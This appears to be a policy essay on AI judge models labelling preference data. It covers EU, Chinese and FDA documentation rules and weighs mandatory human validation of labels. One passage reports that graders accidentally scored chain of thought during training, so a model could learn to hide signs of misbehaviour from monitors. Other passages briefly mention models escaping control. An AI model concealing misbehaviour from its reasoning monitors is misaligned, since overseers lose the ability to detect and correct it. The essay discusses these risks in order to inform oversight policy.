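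Ding and colleagues tested this on collections of invented people with synthetic preferences, buying the true label for 20% of the comparisons. The judge was a small Qwen model, and three much larger models provided the other predictions. On the African collection, with equal priorities and $\rho = 1$, the scores were:

| How the method chose the 20% | Average score | Average for the worst-served tenth |
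|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| At random | 85.5% | 81.8% |
| By the judge's uncertainty | 86.8% | 81.8% |
| WAPA | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Choosing by uncertainty improved the average but did no better than random choice for the worst-served people. In the other three main collections, its advantage for that group was at most 0.6 points.

Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people, with $\rho = 1$, gave them more than a third of the budget and raised their scores by 9 to 10 points, but it lowered the average score and the scores of the worst-served people. Changing $\rho$ to −5 partly reversed these losses but left the chosen group somewhat worse off. Somebody therefore has to decide which people the system should represent best, because the algorithm only implements that choice.

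The priority settings had less effect after training. In tests of four settings on two of the collections, each measure of the trained model's accuracy for people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points. WAPA's advantage over the simpler methods in these tests was at least 0.37 points, so finding the judge's errors mattered more than adjusting the priorities. With double weight for the chosen group and $\rho = -5$, WAPA recovered 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought, compared with 40–49% for choosing by uncertainty.

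Thirteen human raters also ranked a small sample of the trained models' answers by how well they suited the invented people. They ranked WAPA above random and uncertainty-based selection, and about level with training on all the true labels. But the raters were judging on behalf of characters in a description, so it is still unknown whether the method serves real minorities.

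## What regulators now require on record

A developer who divides the labelling between people and a judge model may later have to show a regulator who labelled what and how the labels were checked. AI rules often require "human oversight", which can mean two things. Training oversight is human control over the labels, rules and checks used to train a model. Operational oversight is human control over a system in use.

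A recruiter exercises operational oversight by overruling a program's ranking of job applicants, and training oversight by correcting the labels that teach the program to rank them. A company can have plenty of one and none of the other, so its records should make clear which one they describe.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Others are part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Training on preference labels does not in itself make a chatbot high-risk.

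The European Commission's *Article 14*, from an online edition of the Act that includes the July 2026 amendments, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, overrule it and stop it. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control.

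Labels come under the European Commission's *Article 10*, which sets rules for training, validation and test data. It requires providers to manage annotation and labelling, but does not require a person to do either. The drafters required two people to verify a biometric match, so they could have required human labels too.

Article 10 still makes careless use of synthetic labels risky. A provider must state what it assumes the data measure, which for a preference label means deciding whether it records a fact, a community's opinion or the company's own policy. The provider must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must be representative enough of the people on whom the system will be used and, as far as the intended purpose requires, must take account of the place and setting of use. A provider would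 struggle to meet these conditions with a judge that applies one country's manners everywhere.

The data must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible". This qualification matters for preference labels because annotators often disagree, and some of their disagreements are not errors. The Commission's summary at the top of the page omits the qualification, but the summary is not legally binding.

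Checking for bias may require sensitive information about people, such as their religion or ethnic origin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets providers of high-risk systems use such information to find and correct bias, but only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the information, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. A developer who wants to compare a judge's accuracy across religious groups should therefore plan the deletion before collecting the data.

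### What goes into the EU file

Providers of high-risk systems must also keep technical documentation containing at least the items in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. Several of them bear on preference training:

- what the system is designed to optimise for, and the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices
- where the training data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and the labelling procedures
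- any pre-trained systems or third-party tools used in development
- the tests, the data and metrics used for them, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used
- relevant changes over the system's lifetime

Annex IV also has an entry for human oversight, but it refers to the operational measures in Article 14, so a provider could complete it by describing a stop button. Information about who labelled the data belongs under labelling procedures, where the annex gives supervised learning as an example. Training a reward model on recorded choices is supervised learning, so a provider would struggle to argue that this entry excludes preference labels.

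The signed test reports cover the finished system. The annex does not expressly require a test of the judge that labelled the system's training data. But a provider who has never compared the judge with human labellers would have little evidence that the labels meet Article 10's conditions on errors and bias.

Many developers use another company's model as their judge. Under the European Union's amendments, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company supplying a model, tool or service "used or integrated in" that system, specifying what information and technical access the supplier will give. A judge that only labelled training data may not count as part of the finished system, so the developer should ask for the judge's version history in the contract instead of relying on this rule.

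Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger firms the EU calls small mid-caps, may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission must produce. The form changes how they present the information, but they still have to know it.

### When the EU duties begin

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law. The European Union says it postponed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

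A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can generally go on supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. The amending regulation does not settle whether another round of preference training is a significant change. A developer who expects to retrain a model after the deadline should keep full records now, because annotators' instructions and the version of a judge model will be difficult to reconstruct years later.

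The Commission can also limit some duties, including those in Articles 10 and 14, for products whose own safety law offers equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the products and duties. The decision is particularly relevant to makers of medical devices.

Annex XI separately requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document their training methods and design choices, which would include how they used preference labels. The postponement does not delay these duties because it covers only the chapter on high-risk systems.

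### China's standard for annotation

China has written much more detailed rules for labelling. The Standardization Administration of China's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025) deals entirely with training oversight and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it does not bind every company, but an organisation that claims to follow it must meet its requirements.

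The standard divides labels by purpose into functional labels, which teach a model to do tasks, and safety labels, which make its answers safer. Both can be preference labels, which the standard defines as scores or rankings that annotators give to different answers to the same prompt. One of its examples pairs a helpful description of Beijing with an answer that tells the user to visit Nanjing instead.

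"Safety" has a broad meaning here. In another example, the user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine. The preferred answer explains why the machine is impossible. The rejected answer gives design steps, which counts as a safety failure because they contradict basic science. The list of risks comes from a related national standard, so the developer cannot choose its own.

A preference dataset labelled entirely by a judge model does not clearly fit the standard. The general definition of annotation covers both manual and automated methods, but the definition of preference annotation refers to annotators, whom the standard defines as people. Its rule on generative AI tools also describes them as assisting with the work. An organisation that wants to be safe would name a person responsible for the model's labels and have a second person review them.

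The standard defines four roles for people. An executor produces the label, and a reviewer checks its quality and safety. The same person may not do both in one task. An arbitrator rules on disputed labels, and a supervisor samples everyone's work. All four need training and a recorded test before they start, and again at regular intervals or when the rules change substantially.

### A batch with 400 safety labels

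At least one reviewer has to approve every safety label, and reviewers are people by definition. If more than 5% of the safety labels fail, the whole batch is void. With 400 safety labels, the limit is

$$0.05 \times 400 = 20$$

So a batch is void if it has more than 20 failures. With 20 or fewer, it can remain valid, but the organisation still has to correct the failed labels and check them again.

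The result depends on how many unsafe labels the reviewer catches. Suppose 30 of the 400 labels are unsafe, which is 7.5% and should void the batch. A reviewer who catches 60% of them finds 18, so the batch stands and 12 unsafe labels remain in the training data. The standard also sets no batch size. Twenty-one failures void a batch of 400 safety labels but not a batch of 1,000, where the limit is 50, so an organisation could avoid voiding a bad batch by merging it with a good one.

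The standard also makes two recommendations about quantity, worded less strictly than its requirements. Safety labels should make up at least 3% of all labels, and there should be at least 200 for each type of risk. Four hundred safety labels would meet the first recommendation for a dataset of up to about 13,300 labels, but would meet the second for only two types of risk.

Approving every safety label would be a large job for a developer who relies on a judge. In *Constitutional AI*, the judge supplied 182,831 comparisons about harm, which would take about 3,000 hours to approve at one minute each. The judge would still save the time needed to produce the initial labels, but human labour would again grow with the size of the dataset.

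Functional labels need less human work. An automated tool may check them if people then check a sample of its results, and people must spot-check every batch. The organisation relabels any inaccurate content they find. If they find any illegal or harmful content, the whole batch is void, and the 5% allowance does not apply.

The standard does not set a sample size for the spot-check, though the size greatly affects the chance of finding illegal content. If 1% of the labels in a batch contain illegal content, a random sample of 10 has a 90% chance of missing all of it ($0.99^{10}$), and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance ($0.99^{300}$). An organisation that samples more also risks losing more batches, so it has a reason to sample very little. A developer should set the sample size in advance and record it.

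### What the Chinese standard requires people to write down

For every corrected label, the organisation must record the old and new versions, who made each, and when. For every check, it must record who did it, the date, the result, any problems, and what people did about them. It must also keep logs of activity on the labelling platform detailed enough to trace how the data changed. An assessor later compares these records with the standard. If any item is missing, the organisation fails the heading that item belongs to.

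The Standardization Administration requires an arbitrator to make a final ruling on disputed labels, after which the organisation submits the result, discards it or sends it back for relabelling. The standard does not prevent the organisation from keeping the original labels beside the ruling, so it can comply and still have a record of genuine disagreement, such as 40% of its annotators preferring the other answer.

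### What the US medical regulator recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some health software as medical devices. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guidance of 7 January 2025 on what companies should submit when they seek permission to sell a device that uses AI. It is not binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation. (The document's word "labeling" refers to the device's packaging and instructions. It calls the labelling of data "annotation".)

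The draft pays close attention to the reference standard, which it defines as the best available representative truth about each patient, case or record. A company should explain how it established this standard, how uncertain it is, and what happens when the result is unclear or missing. If clinicians set it, the FDA recommends reporting:

- how many took part, and their qualifications
- what information they saw, and the instructions for grading
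- whether they worked without seeing one another's answers
- how the company combined their answers and settled disagreements
- how much they varied, and whether that is normal for the task

For annotators more generally, the draft recommends describing their expertise, training and instructions, the checks on consistency, and a detailed plan for dealing with wrong annotations. It also recommends that annotators work independently, that test data be kept from the model's developers, and that this data generally come from different clinical sites.

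These recommendations apply to both training and test data but do not require human labels. Companies that use synthetic data should fully explain how they made it and why it suits its purpose. The draft's definition of synthetic data is mainly about artificial patient data, so it is unclear whether a judge's label on a real conversation counts. Explaining the judge's labels in the same way would be prudent.

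The draft's examples of clinical tasks include classifying a disease and outlining an area on a scan, where there is a true condition to find. Preference labels fit less well, because there can be a reference standard in the FDA's sense for whether a reply contains the correct dose but not for whether it is kind enough. For questions like kindness, the entry on variation between clinicians is the most informative. A company that had relied on the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study would have to explain why they agreed so poorly.

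The guidance was still a draft when the FDA planned its work for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the "B-list", guidance the agency intends to publish as resources permit. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (June 2026) reported final guidance on planned changes to AI devices, but no final version of this guidance. Companies should check the FDA's website for one before relying on the draft's wording.

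The guidance on planned changes lets a company describe in advance how it will modify a device and test the result, and then make those changes without a new submission. A company that expects to retrain a model on new preference labels might be able to include the retraining in its plan, along with the test that the judge has to pass each time.

This has little precedent with chatbots. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, but apparently none that uses generative AI. Some health software also falls outside the FDA's authority, including software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. Companies that develop medicines should also consult the joint principles on AI that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued in January 2026.

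### A model record for one dataset

The following record is for an invented dataset of 12,000 preference pairs, used to train an assistant that answers patients' questions after they leave hospital. "EU" means the AI Act will require the entry if the assistant is a high-risk system. "China" means GB/T 45674-2025 requires it of organisations that follow the standard. "FDA" means the draft guidance recommends it. Entries with no label are good practice.

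| Entry | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Answers say when to seek urgent care and never change a prescribed dose. Written rules, version 3 | Required: EU, China |
| Owner of the norm | Medical director for clinical rules, product team for tone | Good practice |
| Annotators | 12 nurses and 3 doctors, trained for two hours and tested | Training and test required: China. Expertise recommended: FDA |
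| Source of labels | 1,200 pairs (10%) labelled by people, 10,800 (90%) by a judge | Labelling procedure required: EU. Exact shares are good practice |
| Judge | Supplier, exact version, full prompt, settings and dates of use | Third-party tools required: EU. The other details are good practice |
| Reference set | 500 separate pairs, each labelled by three people who had not seen the judge's verdicts | Good practice. Independent labelling recommended: FDA |
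| Results by slice | General questions: 387 of 450 agreements (86%). End-of-life care: 23 of 50 (46%). People therefore labelled all 240 training pairs on end-of-life care | Good practice |
| Safety labels | 400, all labelled by people. A second person reviewed each one, and 14 failed (limit: 20) | Required: China |
| Functional labels | People spot-checked 300 of 11,600. Six were inaccurate, and none contained illegal or harmful content | Spot-check required: China. Sample size is good practice |
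| Disagreements | 190 of the 1,200 human-labelled pairs. People relabelled 99 after a misreading or an unclear rule. The other 91 reflected different values | Record of rulings required: China. Variation recommended: FDA. Keeping every original label is good practice |
| Corrections | Old and new label, who gave each, and when | Required: China. Plan for errors recommended: FDA |
| Known gaps | No questions from patients under 18 | Required: EU |
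| Sign-off | Medical director approves the dataset for adult patients only, with name and date | Signed reports on the finished system required: EU. Sign-off on the dataset is good practice |

The table lists the choice of norm and the choice of its owner on separate lines because no rule here expressly requires choosing an owner. Naming one is still worthwhile because it shows who had the authority to settle disputes over values.

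Reporting results by slice is also voluntary, though these results are the best evidence in the record of whether the 10,800 synthetic labels are reliable. The developer should report each result with its margin of error.

An auditor may have to trace a label to a particular annotator, but most readers of the record do not. The developer can protect names and personal details by giving each annotator a code in the main record and keeping the list of names separately, with access limited to the people who need it.

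The record also has to stay current. When the developer retests the judge after a change, it should add the new result with the date and keep the old one. It should also link each version of the trained model to the version of the record that describes its labels. Otherwise, a regulator investigating a harmful answer from an older model could read about a judge that wasn't used to train it.

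## Should documented human oversight of training be mandatory?

In the record for the hospital assistant, the best evidence about the synthetic labels came from the reference set and the results by slice, and both entries were voluntary. For regulated uses such as medical advice or lending, a legislature that wanted more could choose among four policies:

1. No rule on training. Regulators look only at how the finished system behaves.
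2. Disclosure. The developer reports who or what produced the labels, which norm they followed and how it checked them. It may still use a judge for all of them.
3. Human validation of a sample. People label a random sample of pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The developer reports how often the judge agreed with them, in total and for each slice.
4. Human approval of safety labels. A person approves every label about safety before the developer trains on it.

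### Who supports each policy

OpenAI's requests to the US Congress come close to the first policy. In September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the requests as testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release. A law with only these parts could regulate the finished model strictly and still leave labelling to the developer. Other executives want less regulation. Later that month, the heads of top AI companies met President Trump to endorse self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

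The EU already requires a form of disclosure for high-risk systems, whose technical files must describe the labelling procedures. China's voluntary annotation standard contains the fourth policy.

Sample validation, the third policy, has no comparable supporter, though parts of it appear in existing rules. China's standard includes a similar spot-check of functional labels but does not require people to relabel the items without seeing the existing labels. The FDA's draft recommends independent annotators but does not call for testing a judge against them.

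### What a duty could achieve

Suppose a customer who has missed two loan payments asks a bank's chatbot for help. One answer recommends a free debt charity, and the other offers the bank's own refinancing. Training on a preference label makes the chatbot more likely to give one of these answers. If an AI judge supplies the label, perhaps nobody at the bank decided which answer to prefer. Requiring the bank to record the norm behind the label and name its owner would make somebody decide. Disclosure is enough, since the owner can be accountable for the norm without labelling any pairs.

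An auditor needs more than disclosure to check an AI judge's labels. Given 10,000 labels from one judge, the auditor can run it again, but that shows only whether the judge is consistent. With a human-labelled sample, the auditor can count the judge's errors and have other people relabel some of the pairs. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes a wider shift in AI regulation, from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. Validating a sample against human labels fits that shift better than disclosure.

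Mandatory human oversight could also protect groups that a judge misrepresents, since a good overall score can hide poor results for a small group. Checking the judge's labels separately for each group could reveal the problem before training. But testers could also check the finished system's answers for each group, so this is mainly an argument for requiring separate group results, whichever test the law uses.

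Some training faults are hard to detect in the finished model. OpenAI disclosed that LLM graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, during reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Developers read this reasoning to look for signs of misbehaviour, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to leave those signs out. OpenAI's tests found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the reasoning, but the company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

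This incident is a good argument for keeping records of the training signal and letting outsiders examine them. It is a weaker argument for human labels, because the fault was in what the graders could read, and people approving the graders' verdicts one at a time might never have noticed it.

### Costs and side effects

The cost of validating a sample hardly depends on the size of the dataset. If three people each label 500 pairs at $10 a label, the developer pays $15,000, whether the judge labels ten thousand pairs or ten million. By contrast, approving a million safety labels at one minute each takes about 16,700 hours, or more than nine people working full time for a year.

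Even so, $15,000 matters more to a small company than to a large one, and protecting groups raises the cost. Ten slices of 200 pairs, again with three people per pair, would cost $60,000. A regulator could let small companies share reference sets when their products follow the same norm, such as a national rule on debt advice.

An approval rule also depends on the labels existing before training starts. When a judge scores answers directly during reinforcement learning, new answers keep appearing, and training would have to stop while people read them. A strict rule would make this method impractical for safety training. People could still check a random sample of the scores afterwards. Developers would also need new approvals each time they rewrote the judge's instructions and reran the labelling.

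An approval rule would also bring back much of the harmful exposure that AI feedback can spare annotators. To approve a safety label, somebody has to read the exchange, which may describe child abuse or suicide. In *Constitutional AI*, the AI judge labelled over 400 times as many comparisons as researchers had ranked by hand to test it. Validating a sample also exposes people to such material, but the amount is small enough for an employer to limit each person's share and offer support.

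The last objection is that requiring documented oversight may reassure people without making anything safer. In an interview for Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter said that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person looks over it. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how well people catch a machine's mistakes.

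### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

The best-known critique is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021; journal version 2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Second, because of this, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

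One reason for the poor performance is workload. In 2025, the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* reported Green's point that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Another reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Walter also describes the opposite error, distrusting a system that is right. He says training is an obvious but not foolproof remedy, and that there is little research on how to help people such as judges use advice from AI.

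Experiments in 2025 and 2026 on assisted labelling and question-answering found the same bias. Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers moved towards GPT-4's labels after seeing them, and participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* accepted a model's wrong suggestion 61% of the time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, seeing a model's wrong verdict and its reasoning halved the odds of being right, so somebody who would otherwise be right 80% of the time (odds of 4:1) would be right only 67% of the time (2:1).

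Such errors could easily mislead a regulator under an approval rule. Suppose a judge produces 10,000 safety labels, of which 800 (8%) are wrong. Reviewers see each label before approving it, and they correct 312 of the wrong ones but accept the other 488 (61%). The record shows that people approved every label and found errors in only 3.1%, which is below the 5% limit in China's standard.

Suppose people label a random 500 of these pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. If their labels are right, they should disagree with the judge on about 40, or 8%, with a margin of error of 2.4 points, which is enough to show that the true rate exceeds 5%. The 61% comes from a different task, in which the model had low confidence in its answers, so the real rate for safety labels could be higher or lower. But the approval record understates the error rate whenever reviewers accept some of the judge's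 mistakes.

Approval has one advantage here, because it corrects 312 labels while the sample corrects about 40. But reviewers can also reverse correct labels. If they reverse more than 3.4% of the 9,200 labels the judge got right, they add more errors than they remove. That threshold is lower when the judge is more accurate.

### How far the findings apply to labels

Green uses "human oversight" to mean people supervising an algorithm at the moment of a decision, such as whether to grant somebody a benefit. Checking labels differs from this in several ways, most of which make it easier.

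An official who supervises decisions about applicants has to notice each error, because an applicant will suffer from it. In preference training, a single wrong label does almost no damage. Training goes wrong when many labels are wrong in the same direction, and a random sample can reveal such a pattern even though it misses most individual errors. Label checkers also have no applicant waiting for a decision, so several of them can review the same pair.

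Most importantly, the people validating a sample can work without seeing the judge's labels. Green notes that people do better when they form a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. This is awkward in a busy office, where the algorithm is supposed to save time, but simple for 500 pairs. His first criticism therefore applies strongly to approval, where a person reads the machine's label and says yes or no, and much less to sample validation.

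Annotators' labels are harder to check than officials' decisions. An official may eventually learn that a decision was wrong, perhaps through an appeal, but an annotator almost never learns how a label affected a model, so bad habits can persist and the harm seems remote.

Green's second criticism applies to every policy. A bank could use good agreement figures to defend a system it should never have built. Green therefore proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and give empirical evidence for any planned human oversight. The public would review both before an agency could adopt the tool.

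A legislature should meet the same standard when it writes a duty about training. Statistics and experiments with annotators support sample validation, but they fall short of proving that requiring it would make regulated products safer. A trial could test this by having some developers validate their labels and others not, then having independent testers compare the finished systems without knowing which is which.

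### Could tests, audits or safety cases replace the duty?

Testing the finished system has a large advantage over checking labels because it can detect harm from any cause, including the original training text, and a buyer can do it without the seller's help. If a credit model treats otherwise identical applicants differently because of their postcodes, it hardly matters which label was responsible.

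However, somebody still has to decide whether each answer in the test is acceptable, and for questions about norms that again means asking people. If an LLM judge marks the test and makes the same errors as the one that labelled the training data, the model may pass because of the behaviour it learned from the bad labels. Outcome testing can reduce the need for rules on training labels, but only if people check the marking. The tests for GPT-4o's sycophantic update also showed that a test detects only the problems its designers thought to measure.

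An independent auditor makes it harder for a company to choose flattering tests. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The audit requirement starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

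The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final act, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. An auditor checks every year whether the developer has done so. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, may have no financial interest in the developer, and receives the same payment whatever the result. The developer may redact trade secrets from the published report but not from what the auditor sees. A duty to validate labels could use the same arrangement, which would address much of the concern about exposing valuable training data.

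The bill's rules on frameworks, audits and incident reports do not mention preference labels or how a developer should check training data. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning matter under the bill only because the computation they use counts towards the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. An auditor would look at labels only if the developer had committed to checking them in its own framework, so a developer could avoid an audit of its labels by not making that commitment.

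The law also covers few products. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, and about 30 are expected to by 2027. The audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons or a model that escapes control. This definition would exclude a chatbot that gives thousands of patients slightly bad advice.

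California has regulated the auditors instead. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the state's two new laws, saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". Neither law requires anyone to hire an auditor. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029 and sets standards for their independence and reports. SB 813 offers them a voluntary state credential. A company audited under SB 813 can use the audit as evidence in a lawsuit, though it does not settle the case.

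Mondaq's list of what an audit report must contain includes the results, the limits of the audit and any remedies, but nothing about training data. California's audits cover the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor would examine labels only if another law made that necessary. The audit system could enforce a duty concerning labels if another law created one.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the hospital assistant, one claim might be that it does not discourage patients from seeking urgent care. The developer would have to support that claim with evidence, such as tests by nurses, reports from patients and a comparison of the judge's labels with clinicians' labels.

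This approach is more flexible than a fixed duty because a developer need not validate the labels if tests fully support its claim, and has to defend them only if it relies on them. Its weakness is that the developer writes the argument, and a clinic or regulator without technical staff may be unable to tell whether that argument is strong or only well written.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal of 28 September 2026, states that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes models complex in ways that are hard to predict. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Evidence about labels could fit within these categories,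 but none is specifically about it.

OpenAI's main concern is losing control of very capable models. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it went further in November by proposing that developers show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A bank's chatbot could easily meet that threshold and still have learned a bad norm from its judge.

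### A bank that adapts a purchased model

A hypothetical European bank buys a general-purpose model and adapts it to assess loan applications and write to the applicants. The model's developer trained it on two million safety labels from a judge. The bank adds 6,000 preference pairs labelled by another judge. Of these, 1,200 compare letters refusing a loan. One letter in each pair gives the real reason, such as an income too low for the repayments. The other is warm and vague and invites the applicant to try again. The bank's judge prefers the vague letter in three quarters of these pairs.

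| Policy | Duty of the model's developer | Duty of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| No rule on training | None concerning labels | None concerning labels |
| Disclosure | Describe the source of the two million labels, the norms and the checks | Describe the same for its 6,000 pairs, and keep the developer's description on file |
| Sample validation | Compare its judge with people on a random sample and risky slices, and give the bank the results | Have qualified staff label a random 300 of the 6,000 pairs without seeing the verdicts |
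| Approval of safety labels | Have people approve all two million labels, which takes about 33,000 hours at a minute each | Have people approve whichever of its 6,000 labels concern safety |

Without a rule on training, the bank discovers the problem only if somebody tests whether its letters state the reason for refusal. Disclosure doesn't reveal the problem, because the bank can truthfully report that a judge labelled all 6,000 pairs.

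A random sample of 300 would contain about 60 pairs of refusal letters. Staff who know the bank's policy would disagree with the judge on about 45 of them, which is hard to overlook. The bank could then correct the judge's instructions and relabel all 1,200 pairs. Law and bank policy determine whether the letters must give a reason, so compliance staff are suitable annotators. If the bank also wants to know whether a letter is insulting, it should ask people who have applied for loans.

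Approval might not catch the problem. The bank may take safety to cover only fraud, threats and self-harm, in which case nobody reviews the refusal letters. If it does count the labels on those letters as safety labels, its staff will see the judge's choice before they decide and may accept it, especially when the vague letter is pleasant to read.

Sample validation therefore works best of the four policies here, but only for the bank's own pairs, because the bank cannot sample the two million labels it has never seen. A sensible law would place each duty on whoever commissioned the labels and require the developer to pass its results to the bank. If the developer provides nothing, the bank can still test the finished system on its customers' questions, or buy another model.

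Freely downloadable models are harder to fit into this scheme, because a deployer may have no contract under which to ask for information. According to Lambert, none of these models comes with complete records of its human preference data. If the law required a deployer to produce such records, the bank could not legally use any of them, however well they performed in tests. The law would avoid this if it accepted thorough tests of the adapted system in place of the missing records.

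The EU's AI Act already divides other duties between providers and deployers. Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the provider of a high-risk system manages the quality of the data and gives deployers information about the system. A deployer that uses the system to judge creditworthiness must first assess its effect on fundamental rights. Andrews adds that deployers must give the people who oversee the system enough training, authority and support. A bank that turns a general model into a credit-scoring system may itself count as the provider, and would then have both sets of duties.

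California has also placed duties directly on users of AI. SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and SB 1119 requires child-safety audits from operators of companion chatbots. Employers and operators can comply with rules like these without knowing how the training data was labelled.

If the developer finished training the bank's model before the law took effect, it is too late for anyone to approve the labels before training. People can still validate a sample of the labels if the developer kept them and the answers they compared.
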